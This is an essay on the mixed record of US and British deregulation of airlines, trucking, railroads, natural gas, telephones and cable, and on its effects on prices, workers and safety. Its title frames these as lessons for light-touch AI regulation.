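# The mixed record of past deregulation and what it suggests for light-touch AI policy

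## What does deregulation remove, and what can it leave in place?

Deregulation means removing or loosening rules that a government has already placed on an industry. The modern wave began in the United States in the mid-1970s. Congress deregulated airline fares and routes in 1978 and most trucking and railroad rates in 1980, and over the next decades governments around the world loosened rules on telephones, banks, natural gas and electricity. Some of these changes brought lasting price cuts, while others ended in bank failures or blackouts. All of them are called deregulation, although they removed quite different kinds of rules.

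Both supporters and opponents of light-touch AI regulation cite this record. Such regulation relies mainly on general law, voluntary commitments and disclosure, with few binding rules made specifically for AI. Supporters point to the airlines, where officials spent forty years protecting established companies from competitors at travelers' expense. Opponents point to the American savings and loan associations, mortgage lenders that failed in large numbers in the 1980s after Congress loosened the limits on what they could pay depositors and where they could invest. Both examples are accurate, and their implications for AI depend on which rules were removed and which were kept.

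Economic regulation controls prices, who may enter a market and what service firms must offer. Safety regulation, such as aircraft certification, limits physical or other harm to customers and bystanders. Prudential regulation keeps financial firms able to pay what they owe, for instance through regular examinations and a minimum of capital, which is the owners' own money and absorbs losses first. A government can loosen any one of these without changing the other two.

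### One airline ticket, two regulators

A passenger flying from Boston to Washington in 1970 paid a fare and followed a route that the Civil Aeronautics Board (CAB) had approved. Federal control of fares, routes and safety dated from a single 1938 statute (Navasarkian, 2022, *Economic Regulation of the Commercial Aviation Sector*). According to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission, an airline needed a "certificate of public convenience and necessity" from the Board to fly between two cities, and the Board's permission to stop serving that route.

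The Board used this power strictly. *How Airline Markets Work…or Do They?* (Borenstein and Rose, 2014) reports that it in effect let no new national airline into the business after 1938. An existing airline that wanted to fly a rival's route had to show that doing so would not harm the rival. By 1958 a single carrier dominated 23 of the hundred largest city pairs, and two carriers dominated another 57.

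In the Federal Aviation Act of 1958, Congress kept the Board and created a separate Federal Aviation Agency, now the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), to oversee safety. The FAA certifies aircraft, sets the rules for operating them and runs air traffic control.

The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 deregulated fares and routes. According to Kansas State University's summary of the Act, new applicants still had to be "fit, willing, and able" to fly but no longer had to show a public need for their service. The Civil Aeronautics Board was to lose its remaining powers by January 1983 and close by 1985. Until then, the Act listed safety as the highest priority among the factors the Board had to consider. Borenstein and Rose note that the FAA's safety functions have never been deregulated.

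A prudential regulator helped protect the money in a traveler's bank account, but airline tickets had no similar protection. The regulator's bank examiners had nothing to do with air fares.

Airline deregulation was fairly typical in what it left in place. Rose (2014), in *Learning from the Past*, surveys about thirty-five years of reform across industries and finds that governments removed many controls on price and entry. They rarely deregulated risk, product quality, health or environmental impact, and many duties in those areas grew.

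### Why economists wanted the fare rules gone

The usual reason for economic regulation is market power, a firm's ability to hold its price well above cost without losing customers to rivals. A railroad has market power over a power station that can get its coal from no other railroad. By the 1970s, many economists had concluded that airline regulation was creating market power in an industry that would otherwise have had little. They could compare regulated fares with fares on flights within a single state, over which the Civil Aeronautics Board had no authority. Ellig (2020) reports that fares within California and Texas were 50 to 70 percent of the regulated fares over similar distances.

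One explanation was regulatory capture, a regulator's drift toward serving the industry it oversees. According to an essay from the Hoover Institution, J. Michael Roach, a lawyer at the Civil Aeronautics Board from 1967, had to write the justification for awarding a route to a particular airline. Roach's superiors supplied only the airline's name. Roach made up the reasons, and the Board did not change a word. This is one anecdote, but it fits the pattern Borenstein and Rose describe, in which the Board gave lucrative routes to financially weak carriers and used them to reward airlines for serving unprofitable ones.

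The protection did not make the airlines rich. The Board held fares well above the cost of carrying one more passenger, so every airline wanted more passengers at that price. Because airlines could not offer discounts, they competed by adding flights, since travelers favor the airline with the most convenient schedule. Rivals then had to add flights too. Planes flew emptier, and the cost per passenger rose toward the fare. When the Board raised fares to restore profits, the airlines added still more flights. By the early 1970s the average plane was less than half full, whereas planes on California's unregulated routes had been more than 71 percent full in the early 1960s. Ellig concludes that the Board was failing at its own stated goal of stabilizing the industry's profits.

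So capture cannot be the whole explanation. Even an honest Board would have needed to know which routes and schedules were efficient, and it had no way to find out. Alfred Kahn, the economist who chaired the Board in 1977 and 1978, used this as an argument that it should stop making those decisions. Rose quotes him recalling that he told people in 1978 that it made no sense to leave the design of airline routes to "an ignorant person like me."

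Economists in those years also developed a theoretical argument for deregulation, called the theory of contestable markets. Suppose only one airline flies a route. If a competitor can move a plane onto the route next week, undercut the fare, and move the plane elsewhere when the profit is gone, the airline has reason to keep its fare low before anyone enters. The threat of entry then holds down prices as a price cap would. The argument requires that a newcomer can leave without losing much of what it spent to get in. Air routes looked like a good case because planes, unlike railroad track, can be moved.

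Even for airlines, the theory that the threat of entry is enough to hold down fares proved too optimistic. Borenstein and Rose find that fares have stayed higher on routes with few competitors and at airports that one carrier dominates. Most economists' case for deregulation still held, because it did not depend on perfect markets. Looking back in 1990, Kahn argued more modestly in *Deregulation* that even quite imperfect competition is better than direct control wherever it is feasible.

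The case for relying on competition assumes that the people who bear a cost can take their business elsewhere. An externality is a cost that falls on people outside the transaction. A family living under a flight path isn't the airline's customer, so it can't switch to a rival, and more airlines mean more noise over its house. Competition can also discourage airlines from reducing noise, since an airline that pays for quieter engines has higher costs than a rival that doesn't. Proof that fare control was wasteful is therefore not evidence against noise limits.

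Two other problems remain when competitors enter a market. Moral hazard is the incentive to take more risk when someone else will bear the loss. A lender with government-insured deposits, for example, can make speculative loans because the insurer pays if they go bad. Tail risk is the chance of a rare loss so large that it can outweigh many years of ordinary gains. An insurer can make money on earthquake policies for thirty years and lose all of it in one earthquake. Competition doesn't remove either problem, and a cautious firm may lose customers to a reckless one during years without large losses.

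Kahn, a committed deregulator, accepted this. The savings and loan failures had shown, he wrote, that "economic deregulation cannot mean firing the police force." Because the government still insured deposits, freeing lenders to compete made bank examinations and capital requirements more necessary.

### Matching the tool to the defect

Stephen Breyer turned this kind of reasoning into a general method. He was a Harvard law professor who ran Senator Edward Kennedy's 1975 hearings on airline regulation and later sat on the Supreme Court. He set out the method in *Analyzing Regulatory Failure* (1979) and then in a book, *Regulation and Its Reform* (1982). It starts by identifying the defect in the market, such as monopoly or pollution, because each defect calls for its own remedy. Breyer argued that regulation tends to fail when the government chooses a tool suited to a different defect.

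Control of prices and entry is a tool for natural monopolies, where one firm can serve the whole market more cheaply than several could. In 1938 Congress applied it to the airlines, an industry with many small carriers, because it feared they would ruin one another. Alfred Kahn regulated New York's utilities before moving to the Civil Aeronautics Board. In an essay hosted by the Cato Institute, he observed that competition was mostly not feasible in the utilities, so the regulator had to work actively for efficient results, while in the airlines the main obstacle to efficiency seemed to be regulation itself.

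Breyer thought some badly chosen rules should be replaced rather than simply removed. A review of his book carried by the bookseller Abbey's gives the example of pollution. Emission standards are expensive to administer, discourage voluntary compliance, and treat a factory that could cut its emissions cheaply the same as one that could not. Breyer preferred that the government sell rights to pollute. Factories that could cut emissions cheaply would do so and buy fewer rights, and total emissions would still be limited. Pollution is a real problem that still needs a rule, whereas on most air routes there was little left for fare regulation to correct.

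For any proposal to deregulate, it is useful to ask what the rule was for and what will serve that purpose once it is gone. The replacement is often antitrust law, better inspection or a duty to disclose. Kahn acknowledged a weakness in relying on such replacements. Deregulators complain that regulators lack information, wisdom and good incentives, yet they rely on other officials to police mergers and examine banks, and those officials may be no better. Kahn thought this problem could sometimes, though not usually, make full regulation the lesser evil.

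Rose argues that one has to compare imperfect markets with imperfect regulation, and it's easy to make the comparison unfair by expecting only one of them to be perfect. Which one scholars scrutinize more depends partly on fashion. An essay in the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Challenges to Business in the Twenty-First Century* describes how academics shifted their attention from market failures to government failures, and suggests that the 2008 financial crisis may call for another shift.

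### How to judge an episode

Air fares fell after deregulation in 1978, but they had been falling about as fast before it. Borenstein and Rose calculate that the average price per mile, after inflation, fell by 2.0 percent a year in the decade after deregulation and by 2.1 percent a year in the decade before. The drop in fares alone is therefore weak evidence that deregulation lowered them. Measuring its effect requires comparing actual fares with what they would have been without deregulation, which no one can observe.

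Economists have to estimate what fares would have been under continued regulation. For the airlines they can use the Civil Aeronautics Board's own fare formula, which the Department of Transportation still updates for changes in cost. By that measure, fares in 2011 were about 26 percent lower than they would have been under regulation. But the formula assumes planes 55 percent full, and in 2011 they were 83 percent full. Borenstein and Rose show that spreading the costs over the extra passengers eliminates the estimated gain. That correction seems too large, since the Board's rules were a major reason planes flew half empty, and fuller planes may be partly an achievement of deregulation. Regulation would also have changed over thirty years. The estimate is useful, but changing one assumption alters it greatly. Comparisons like the one between California's fares and the Board's are more persuasive,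 because the two systems operated at the same time with similar aircraft.

How airline deregulation is judged also depends on the period examined. Forty-seven new airlines had joined the industry by 1984, which would have looked like a triumph of competition at the time. Of the carriers that had begun interstate service by then, only seven were still operating in 1990, when deregulation might have looked like a failure. Low-cost airlines did eventually become significant competitors across the country, but Rose points out that this took decades.

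Tail risk makes deregulation much harder to evaluate. Suppose that loosening a rule saves $1 billion a year but raises the yearly chance of a $100 billion disaster from 1 percent to 3 percent. The extra expected loss is 2 percent of $100 billion, or $2 billion a year, so the change is a bad one. But the chance of going ten years without a disaster is still about 74 percent (0.97^10), and in that case reviewers would find $10 billion in savings and no disaster losses. A decade of good results is therefore weak evidence about rare catastrophes, even though it is decent evidence about prices.

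Finally, some groups can lose even when average fares fall. In 2011 nearly a third of economy passengers paid more than they would have under the old formula, and fares had fallen less on short routes than on long ones. Regulation had probably raised airline workers' pay by 10 to 15 percent. Washington Monthly's *Terminal Sickness* (2012) argues the case of mid-sized cities such as Cincinnati, which the Board's rules had guaranteed service comparable to that of similar places. Rose notes that much of the loudest criticism of deregulation came from groups that had benefited from the old rules. That is a reason to check their claims, but their losses still count. Some of those losses are matched by passengers' gains, as when lower wages pay for cheaper tickets, whereas what a plane crash or a blackout destroys is lost to everyone. A government can compensate losers without keeping the rule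 that favored them. Congress did this for the smallest towns in 1978, when it guaranteed them air service for ten years, with subsidies where necessary. The subsidies were supposed to end in the 1980s, but political pressure has kept them going.

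## Where did deregulation succeed, and how large were the gains?

The best-documented gains came in American transportation. Winston's *U.S. Industry Adjustment to Economic Deregulation* (1998) estimated that cheaper and better service from airlines, railroads and trucking companies was worth roughly $50 billion a year (in 1996 dollars) to customers, with no loss of safety. Natural gas and long-distance telephone calls also became much cheaper.

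Most of these industries started with almost identical rules for entering the business, leaving it and setting prices. Congress had copied much of the wording of its 1887 railroad law into the laws for trucks, airlines and telephones, according to a paper from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC). Winston finds that once those rules loosened, operating costs fell by 25 to 75 percent after inflation, depending on the industry, and competition forced companies to pass much of the saving on to customers. Winston credits deregulation with most, but not all, of the fall in costs.

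### Airlines

Once airlines could set their own fares, they could discount seats that would otherwise have flown empty. Kahn reports in *Airline Deregulation* that by 1990 discount tickets accounted for 91 percent of the miles passengers flew, at an average of 65 percent below the posted coach fare. Airlines filled 52.6 percent of their seats in the ten years before 1978 and 61 percent in the twelve years after. They also fitted more seats into each plane, raising the average from 137 in 1977 to about 153 in 1988. Together these changes mean a typical flight carried roughly 93 passengers instead of 72, which spread the cost of the crew and takeoff over more people.

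Freedom over routes mattered as much. The Civil Aeronautics Board had awarded routes one at a time, which left airlines with networks of separate point-to-point flights. After 1978 they rebuilt those networks around hubs, airports where many flights arrive at about the same time and passengers change planes. If an airline connects twenty cities through one hub, one extra flight from one of those cities, timed to meet the others, gives that city's residents a new departure to the hub and the other nineteen cities.

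Flights became more frequent after deregulation, which economists had not expected. Regulated airlines had competed by adding flights, so the natural prediction was that flights would become less frequent once airlines could compete on price. Steven Morrison and Clifford Winston later valued the extra frequency at $10.3 billion a year in 1993 dollars, compared with the $12.4 billion that passengers saved on fares. Bailey (1992), in *Airline Deregulation*, judged that travelers had gained more from frequency than from lower fares.

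*The Economic Effects of Airline Deregulation* (Morrison and Winston, 1986), the first major estimate, also found gains from more convenient schedules. It estimated that if deregulation had been in effect in 1977, the last full year before the Act, travelers would have gained about $6 billion that year and airlines $2.5 billion. A review in the magazine *Regulation* (1986) called the size of the estimate astounding, at 35 percent of the airlines' 1977 revenue. Business travelers gained the most because a convenient schedule is worth a lot to people whose time is valuable. Many people had assumed that business travelers lost, since they often paid full fare. Much of the measured benefit therefore depends on the value economists assign to an hour of a traveler's time.

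The fare savings depend less on such judgments, but they are smaller than the raw price decline. Kahn reports that the average price per mile fell 30 percent after inflation between 1976 and 1990. The best estimates he knew of put deregulated fares only 10 to 18 percent below what the old formulas would have produced, a saving of $5 billion to $10 billion a year. On those figures, deregulation accounts for roughly a quarter to a half of the decline.

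Winston cites an estimate that competition from Southwest Airlines produced 31 percent of the saving, compared with 10 percent for competition from all other new entrants and 18 percent for competition among the established airlines. More efficient operations accounted for the remaining 41 percent. Southwest had begun as one of the unregulated airlines flying only within Texas.

### Trucks and railroads

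The Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC) decided which trucking companies could carry goods between states and approved their rates. A license might let a company haul a product in one direction but carry nothing back. The Motor Carrier Act of 1980 made licenses much easier to get and loosened control of rates. Moore's *Rail and Truck Reform* recounts that defenders of the old system had predicted chaos and cutthroat competition, followed by a few large companies taking over. But the number of interstate trucking firms, which had been declining for four decades, rose from about 16,000, according to Rose (1988) in *An Economic Assessment of Surface Freight Transportation Deregulation*, and nearly doubled within the decade. Trucks ran fewer miles empty, and companies began to guarantee delivery times, which let factories keep smaller stocks of parts.

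Estimates of how much deregulation lowered trucking prices depend heavily on the method. In Winston's before-and-after figures, rates per mile fell by at least 75 percent for full truckloads and at least 35 percent for smaller shipments. Studies that tried to isolate the effect of deregulation up to 1985 found reductions of only 3 percent and 17 percent. Part of the gap arises because Winston's figures run into the 1990s. Another part arises because truckload carriers had largely stopped handling small shipments, which cost more to carry, so their average rate would have fallen even if no customer had received a better price. The smaller estimates still imply that shippers saved at least $6.8 billion a year in 1977 dollars.

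Railroads' return on equity, the yearly profit on the owners' investment, was under 3 percent in the 1970s, and several large railroads had gone bankrupt. The Interstate Commerce Commission protected them from competition but also made them keep thousands of miles of unprofitable track. By 1980 many railroads wanted to end this arrangement, Kahn recalls, and their support helped pass the Staggers Rail Act. The Act let railroads set most of their own rates and sign private contracts with shippers. It kept a limit on some rates to protect customers that only one railroad could serve.

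Average rail rates fell 46 percent after inflation between 1982 and 1996, although economists had expected the Act to rescue the railroads by letting them charge more, or at least to leave rates roughly unchanged. Jerry Ellig attributes at least a third of that drop (about 15 percentage points), and possibly much more, to deregulation. Some of the rest came from a shift toward coal and other bulk goods that are cheap to haul. The industry's return on equity rose above 8 percent over the same period.

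Railroads could charge less and still earn higher profits because their costs fell so far. They abandoned a third of their track and sold other lines to small companies with lower labor costs. Contracts let them plan cars and crews around a known volume of freight, and by the late 1990s more than half of rail traffic moved under such contracts. Productivity grew by 6 to 7 percent a year from 1981 to 1988. Trains also became faster and more punctual, which was worth another $2 billion to $6 billion a year (in 1977 dollars) to shippers.

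Winston explains that economists failed to predict all this because they had mostly used models in which a company's technology and methods stay the same. In such a model, deregulation can only move prices closer to existing costs, and a railroad can't find a cheaper way to run. For the same reason, economists underestimated the airlines' hubs.

Economists had also worried that two railroads serving the same customers would keep prices high. Darius Gaskins taught that theory as a professor at Berkeley before becoming chief executive of the Burlington Northern railroad. According to Winston, Gaskins learned on the job that two rivals often compete fiercely on price.

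### Natural gas

Federal regulators kept the price of natural gas too low, unlike airline regulators, who had kept prices too high. After a Supreme Court decision in 1954, the government capped what producers could charge for gas sold across state lines. Costello and Graniere (1997) list the below-market price first among that system's inefficiencies. Customers wanted more gas at the capped price than producers would supply, and in the winter of 1976–77 shortages shut down thousands of businesses and put hundreds of thousands of people temporarily out of work.

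Congress began phasing out the price caps on natural gas in 1978, and the last ones expired at the start of 1993. The shortages almost disappeared. Prices then fell by at least 30 percent after inflation for households and by more for businesses, according to Winston's before-and-after figures. However, world oil prices collapsed in 1986, and many factories could burn either oil or gas, so deregulation explains only part of the fall in gas prices. The end of the shortages is stronger evidence for deregulation, since price caps below the market level directly explain the shortages.

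Competition in gas also required a rule that pipelines carry other companies' gas. A town may have only one pipeline, and a producer who can't use it can't sell there. Regulators therefore gave independent shippers access and continued to control what the pipeline could charge them. Interstate pipelines owned 78 percent of the gas they carried in 1982 and less than a third by 1987. The rest belonged to producers and customers who had made their own deals. A similar plan for electricity, which is far harder to store, went badly in California.

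### Telephones and cable television

American regulators long kept the price of long-distance calls high so that local service could be cheap. That gave large companies a reason to avoid the telephone network, and microwave radio made this possible. In 1959 the FCC allowed them to build their own microwave links. Over the next two decades it reluctantly let new companies, such as MCI, sell long-distance service to the public. In 1982 AT&T, which owned most of the national network, settled a government antitrust suit by agreeing to give up its local telephone companies. Kahn notes that nobody had planned this sequence, although each decision led naturally to the next.

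In the nine years after AT&T's breakup, the price of an interstate call fell from 13.8 to 7.5 cents a minute. Those figures exclude the fees that long-distance companies paid local ones, so lower fees don't explain the decline. But local rates rose 3.3 percent a year from 1983 to 1989 as the old subsidy for local service shrank, so households that made few long-distance calls could easily have ended up with higher bills.

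Mobile phone prices fell even more. Until the mid-1990s the FCC licensed only two cellular companies in each area. In 1994 and 1995 it auctioned more radio spectrum, which brought at least two more competitors into each market. Mobile companies collected over 80 cents per minute of calls in 1992 and 4 cents in 2008. The economist Thomas Hazlett estimates the benefit to consumers at $212 billion a year, the difference between what they would have been willing to pay and what they did pay. But deregulation accounts for only part of that benefit. Digital equipment lets the same spectrum carry far more calls, so prices would have fallen considerably even with two companies. The auctions also only partly deregulated the industry. The government still decided who could use which frequencies, but it licensed more companies and let them choose what to offer.

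Cable television rates, by contrast, rose after deregulation. A 1984 federal law stopped local governments from controlling the price of basic cable, but most towns still had only one cable company. Congress brought price controls back in 1992. The evidence against deregulation is mixed, however, because cable companies added channels and kept gaining subscribers, and Winston thinks the return of price controls probably left consumers worse off. Prices were lower where two cable companies competed, so the 1984 law might have worked much better if it had included a way to create competition.

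### How large was the total?

Advocates of deregulation often cite a gain of 7 to 9 percent, sometimes described as a share of gross domestic product (GDP). The figure comes from a 1993 article by Winston and is plausible only as a share of the deregulated industries' output. Deseret News' *Deregulation is a success story* (1993), reporting on Winston's work, put consumers' savings at $30 billion to $40 billion a year. American GDP was then almost $7 trillion, so 7 to 9 percent would have been about $500 billion to $600 billion.

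The quoted range fits the smaller base much better. Fully regulated industries produced 17 percent of national output in 1977 and less than 9 percent by 1988, according to the NBER's *How Deregulation Spurs Growth*, so industries making up about 8 percent of the economy had left full regulation. That share would have been worth around $550 billion in 1993. Savings of $30 billion to $40 billion are 5 to 7 percent of that amount, which is close to the quoted range, but about half of one percent of the whole economy.

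The Council of Economic Advisers' *Regulatory Reform Unleashes the Economy* (2020) reached a compatible conclusion. It claimed that twenty of the Trump administration's own deregulatory actions would raise real incomes by 1.3 percent, and that airline and trucking deregulation had smaller effects. The Council had an obvious reason to make the older reforms look small, but an administration so favorable to deregulation is unlikely to have overlooked a gain of 7 percent of GDP. Half a percent of national output every year is still a large gain from repealing a few statutes.

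### Who lost

Truck drivers lost the most among workers. Regulation had let trucking companies charge high rates and share some of the proceeds with their employees, and wages fell when new firms undercut those rates. Railroad workers largely kept their wages, but many lost their jobs. Airline employment grew. Winston judges that workers lost at most a modest fraction of what consumers gained. Some Black drivers also gained. The old licensed companies had employed relatively few of them, but new firms hired more for these better-paid jobs, and the wage gap between Black and white drivers narrowed.

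The hubs that made flying more convenient also left some travelers paying higher fares. Most hubs can support only one large airline, and a rival without connecting passengers finds it hard to compete there. In 1990 the Department of Transportation found that passengers at the eight hubs with the least competition paid 18.7 percent more than passengers on similar routes elsewhere, after adjusting for distance and traffic. Fares elsewhere were also deregulated, and deregulated fares were on average 10 to 18 percent below the regulated level. Passengers at these hubs were therefore paying very roughly what they would have paid under regulation, though they had more flights to choose from.

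Kahn blamed the government for much of this. The Department of Transportation had the power to stop airlines from merging with direct competitors, but by the early 1990s it had never used it. Between 2008 and 2014 the Justice Department approved four more mergers, which cut the number of large airlines from eight to four, and by 2021 the four largest controlled nearly two-thirds of the domestic market.

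Sources disagree about how much those mergers hurt passengers. In *Comments to the Departments of Justice and Transportation Regarding Competition*, ITIF, a Washington think tank, argues that national market share is the wrong measure because travelers choose among the airlines on a particular route. It reports that the average number of competitors per route has risen slightly over three decades and that 90 percent of domestic passengers fly on routes with at least one discount airline. Much of its data comes from Compass Lexecon, a consulting firm that typically works for airlines. ITIF is right about the measure, but a national average can rise while competition disappears at particular airports. According to a recent Washington Monthly essay, one carrier had more than half the traffic at 40 of the country's 100 biggest airports in 2015.

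### Were fares already falling?

The most thorough attack on airline deregulation, an essay in Washington Monthly, disputes the gains. It points out that, after adjusting for inflation, flying from Boston to Los Angeles typically cost $4,439 in 1941 but only $915 by 1978. Energy prices fell in the 1980s, which would have lowered fares under any system. The essay cites a 1990 Economic Policy Institute study which found that, after adjusting for fuel costs, fares fell faster in the decade before deregulation than in the decade after.

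Kahn answers that the earlier decline came largely from jets and then jumbo jets. An airline can replace propellers with jets only once, so there was no reason to expect fares to keep falling at the old rate. Washington Monthly replies that regulation helped bring in the jets, because steady profits allowed airlines to buy new planes. That is plausible, but those airlines also spent money flying half-empty planes.

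Evidence from the 1960s avoids both the fuel problem and the question of trends. Borenstein and Rose describe a study by the economist Theodore Keeler, who estimated what it would cost an efficient airline to fly each route. His estimates came within about 3 percent of actual fares on unregulated routes inside single states. On the routes the Board regulated, 1968 fares were 20 to nearly 100 percent above his cost estimates. Regulated fares were clearly too high, though nobody can say exactly how quickly they would have fallen under continued regulation.

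Low fares can also come at someone else's expense. U.S. airlines lost more than $68 billion over the 2000s, according to Washington Monthly, and several went bankrupt and defaulted on their pension obligations. Recessions and fuel prices caused part of this, but to the extent that fares were too low to cover costs, some of the passengers' savings came from investors and retired employees. Measuring the gains by fares alone would leave out those losses.

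Washington Monthly also argues that the Board's pricing policy helped cities such as St. Louis compete with New York for advertising firms and conventions. The Board kept the price per mile roughly equal across the country, so busy routes subsidized quiet ones. The essay notes that regional incomes were converging at the time. When the policy ended, some places quickly lost service. Senator Robert Byrd of West Virginia apologized in 1986 for voting for deregulation, saying that some fares in the state had quadrupled.

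Kahn and ITIF respond with figures on small towns, which gained 35 to 40 percent more scheduled departures on average, though on smaller and less comfortable planes. A net 95 towns lost service between 1978 and 1991, compared with 137 during the last decade of regulation. ITIF reports that large airlines more recently increased seats to and from small communities by 29 percent over a decade. These figures don't fully address the complaint from mid-sized cities, because a business in Cincinnati or Memphis that relied on nonstop flights gains little from better service to small towns. Delta closed its hubs in both cities after a 2008 merger. Discount airlines took over some of the empty gates, but they may not fly where business travelers need to go.

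It is harder to show that deregulation held back such regions. Regional incomes stopped converging at about the time the Board closed, but American manufacturing and banking were changing in the same years, and Washington Monthly does not separate the effects. Winston cites a finding that about 90 percent of the difference in gains between busy and quiet air routes reflects the higher cost of serving the quiet ones. This suggests that smaller cities mostly lost a subsidy, which Congress could have replaced with an explicit one, as it did for the smallest towns.

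## Did safety suffer when markets were freed?

In most industries where governments deregulated prices and market entry but kept their safety rules, accident rates continued to fall. The worst failures came where governments weakened safety checks, by leaving them to companies with a stake in the result or by letting the rules fall out of date.

Competition could have made flying more dangerous even with every safety rule in place. An airline that cuts its fares has less to spend on mechanics, and passengers can't see the difference. Moses and Savage (1990), in *Aviation Deregulation and Safety*, note that crashes are so rare, and seem so random, that they have little lasting effect on which airline people choose. Savage later argued that such market failures give mainstream airlines little reason to compete on safety. An airline that did more than the FAA required in 1977 might therefore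 have cut back toward the minimum once it had to compete on price.

### Airline accidents before and after 1978

The raw numbers of airline accidents and deaths fell after deregulation. In *Making Sense of the Airline Safety Debate*, an article opposing any return to fare regulation, McKenzie (1991) reports that major airlines averaged 46.5 accidents a year on domestic routes from 1955 to 1977 and 21.6 from 1978 to 1990. Deaths fell from 168 a year to 122, although people were flying far more. But the earlier period includes the propeller planes of the 1950s, so almost any later period would look safer by comparison. Moses and Savage compare periods closer together and find that large jet airlines had 36 percent fewer accidents per departure in 1979–87 than in 1970–78.

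Accidents, like fares, had already been falling before deregulation. Savage (1999), in *Aviation Deregulation and Safety in the United States*, extended the 1960–78 trend forward and compared it with what happened. Deaths per mile flown stayed close to the trend until a cluster of unusually deadly crashes in 1994–96. But accidents per departure stopped falling around 1980 and ended up well above the trend. The two measures diverged partly because flights became longer. Most accidents happen near takeoff or landing, so a longer flight adds miles without adding much risk.

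Savage considers it a stretch to blame deregulation for stalled progress in airline safety, though a critic could read the accident figures that way. The great improvements of the 1960s and 1970s came from jets and better air traffic control, and neither changed much again before the mid-1990s. A critic would have to show that deregulation held back the next generation of technology. Savage doubts that it did, because the existing jets worked well and cheap fuel gave airlines little reason to replace them.

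Insurers also had a financial stake in whether safety suffered. McKenzie cites Morrison and Winston's estimate that airlines' insurance rates were 22 percent lower than they would have been without deregulation.

Passengers from small towns did take on more risk. Large airlines gave up many of their quieter routes to commuter airlines, which flew small propeller planes. Between 1979 and 1985, commuter airlines had 1.27 deaths per million boardings, compared with 0.38 for the large jet airlines. The rate for the twenty biggest commuter airlines was 0.67. The gap overstates the added danger, because commuter flights made about half as many stops as the jets, which had often stopped at several towns along the way. The gap also narrowed quickly. In 1978 the government had tightened the rules on commuter airlines' pilots, maintenance and equipment, and growing traffic led the airlines to buy larger,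 safer planes.

Savage estimates that deregulation caused 9 to 12 additional deaths a year in the air and prevented 200 to 300 on the roads, because cheap tickets led people to fly instead of drive. The number of lives saved on the roads is very uncertain. McKenzie gives one estimate of almost 1,700 a year, from a statistical model of car travel, and another of only 27, which assumes that 5 percent of the extra flying replaced driving. Even the lowest estimate is higher than Savage's figure for additional deaths in the air.

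Government inspectors did not keep up with the airline industry. Between 1978 and 1985, the number of large jet airlines rose from 60 to 148, while FAA inspectors per airline fell from 4 to 1.5. The agency later admitted that certifying new airlines had left routine inspections mostly undone. (Examinations of savings and loans became less frequent at about the same time.) When an Air Florida jet crashed in Washington in 1982, official investigators partly blamed weak FAA oversight of how the airline certified its pilots.

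Overall accident rates did not rise in those years. From 1984 the FAA carried out major safety audits and moved to rebuild its staff. Moses and Savage think nobody can know how close the country came to a worse outcome. They blame Congress and the Department of Transportation for pursuing contradictory policies. Governments that favor deregulation also tend to want lower spending, but an industry with more companies and more flights needs more inspectors.

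### Did struggling airlines crash more often?

An industry's average safety record can hide problems at its weakest companies. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, examined 35 large American passenger airlines between 1957 and 1986. Rose's model predicts an airline's accidents in a given year by multiplying its number of flights by an accident rate. That rate depends on the airline's operating margin in the previous year, roughly the share of revenue left after operating costs. Using the previous year's margin helps avoid mistaking losses caused by a crash for a cause of that crash. The model also accounts for flight length, the airline's experience, its share of international flights, conditions in Alaska and industry-wide changes.

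Less profitable airlines had more accidents the following year, especially if they were small or midsize. Moses and Savage estimate that a 10 percent change in operating margin implied a change of 30 percent or more in the accident rate of the smaller jet airlines, but they add that the estimate is imprecise. The average airline in the sample had 1.35 accidents a year and a fatal one only about every six years, so a few accidents more or fewer could change the result noticeably.

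Peter Madsen later studied 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007 and found, according to Brigham Young University, that they were safest when doing either much better or much worse than in the recent past. Each 10 percent gap between an airline's results and its profit goal was associated with a 7 percent lower chance of an accident. One possible explanation is that managers are most tempted to cut maintenance spending when a small saving would let them reach their target. If so, the airline closest to bankruptcy isn't necessarily the one that most needs watching.

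The evidence on new airlines is also divided. According to McKenzie and Savage, Adib Kanafani and Theodore Keeler compared airlines from 1982 to 1985 and found that new ones were no less safe than established ones and, if anything, spent relatively more on maintenance. But Arnold Barnett and Mary Higgins found a higher risk of death per flight on jet airlines started after 1978. Concern about new airlines returned in 1996, when a plane flown by the young discount airline ValuJet caught fire and crashed near Miami, killing all 110 people aboard. ValuJet had to stop flying after reports of maintenance irregularities, and senior FAA officials resigned or retired.

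Rose's results don't settle whether deregulation was good or bad for safety. Settling that would require knowing how much deregulation changed airlines' profits, and whether airlines had previously spent too much or too little on safety. Rose suggests using the results instead to decide where the FAA should send its inspectors.

### Trucks and railroads

Fatal crashes per mile driven by large trucks fell over the two decades after deregulation, even though safety was more likely to suffer in trucking. Deregulation cut drivers' pay, and drivers who earn by the mile have a reason to drive too fast or for too long. Most people who die in truck crashes are in other vehicles, so trucking companies' customers have little reason to demand caution.

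Congress tightened safety rules while it loosened economic ones. The 1980 law that opened up trucking also raised the amount of insurance companies had to carry. A 1982 law paid states to inspect trucks at the roadside, and a 1986 law set national standards for drivers' licenses and stopped drivers from spreading their violations over licenses from several states. Cars and roads were also becoming safer, so the falling crash rate doesn't prove that low pay is harmless. Michael Belzer and colleagues later found that better-paid drivers at J.B. Hunt, a large trucking company, had fewer crashes. Higher pay attracts and keeps experienced drivers, which would explain part of that difference.

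Deregulation probably improved safety on the railroads. Many railroads in the 1970s were too poor to maintain their track properly, and trains derailed on it. After the 1980 Staggers Act, the railroads earned enough to repair their main lines, and they abandoned much of the track they couldn't afford to maintain. The number of train accidents fell by more than half during the 1980s. Federal track standards and inspections remained in force throughout. This fits Rose's finding about airlines, though the railroads' finances were improving.

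Britain broke up and privatized its national railway in the mid-1990s. Railtrack, the company that took over the track, hired contractors to maintain it. In October 2000 a cracked rail broke under a train near Hatfield, and four people died. Railtrack didn't know how many of its other rails had similar cracks, so it imposed emergency speed limits across the country, which disrupted travel for months. But Andrew Evans, who studied British train accidents before and after privatization, found fewer overall afterward than expected from the earlier trend.

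### Nuclear power under competition

Nuclear power is a harder test because the worst possible accident is much larger and the law limits how much a plant's owner would have to pay for it. For decades American utilities had owned all the reactors, and state regulators set electricity prices to cover the utilities' costs. A utility whose reactor often broke down could usually recover the cost of replacement power from its customers, so it had little financial reason to run the reactor well.

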